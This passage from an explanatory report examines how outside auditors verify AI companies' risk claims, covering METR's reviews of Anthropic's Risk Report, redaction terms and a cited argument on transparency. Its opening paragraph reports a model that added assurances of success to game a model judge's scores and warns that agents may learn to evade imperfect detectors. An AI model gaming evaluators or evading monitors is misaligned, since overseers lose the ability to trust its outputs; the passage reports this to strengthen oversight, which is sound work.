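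A checker can also lose its independence when it is used in training. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may likewise learn to evade it. If a firm's supplier uses one checker in training, the firm's auditor should use a different one that was not used in that training.

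### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

When a company publishes an assessment of its own AI models, outsiders have the same difficulty as an auditor reading an agent's final report, because the company did the work, chose the evidence and wrote the account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concern known misalignment and how well safeguards would contain it. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

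In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

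The withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Members of the public can learn this from the review, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted the examples correctly.

METR's own access further limited what it could check. A reviewer who sees only an internal report can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but not whether that evidence is complete or the examples are typical. To judge that, the reviewer would need the transcripts and an independent record to compare them with. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had such a record in the agents' message board.

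Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they changed only minor wording and some points of method during Anthropic's review, none of their conclusions. Anthropic could have blocked the criticism and didn't, so the veto gives no reason to doubt that criticism. A wholly favourable review under the same terms would be weaker evidence, because readers couldn't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one.

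The terms had improved by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger by mid-July.

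Auditors can provide a modest but useful safeguard by stating whether the information they redacted was important to their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR then knows that the published argument is essentially complete. A firm could ask for the same statement from an auditor who sees its agent's full logs but publishes only a summary.

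In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside verification can achieve much yet. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's numbered claims move towards that structure, but "expected harm from known misalignment is low" is still a judgement that no single log entry could establish. The claim that an agent paid €48,200 after a manager approved the payment is far easier to check, if the firm kept the records.
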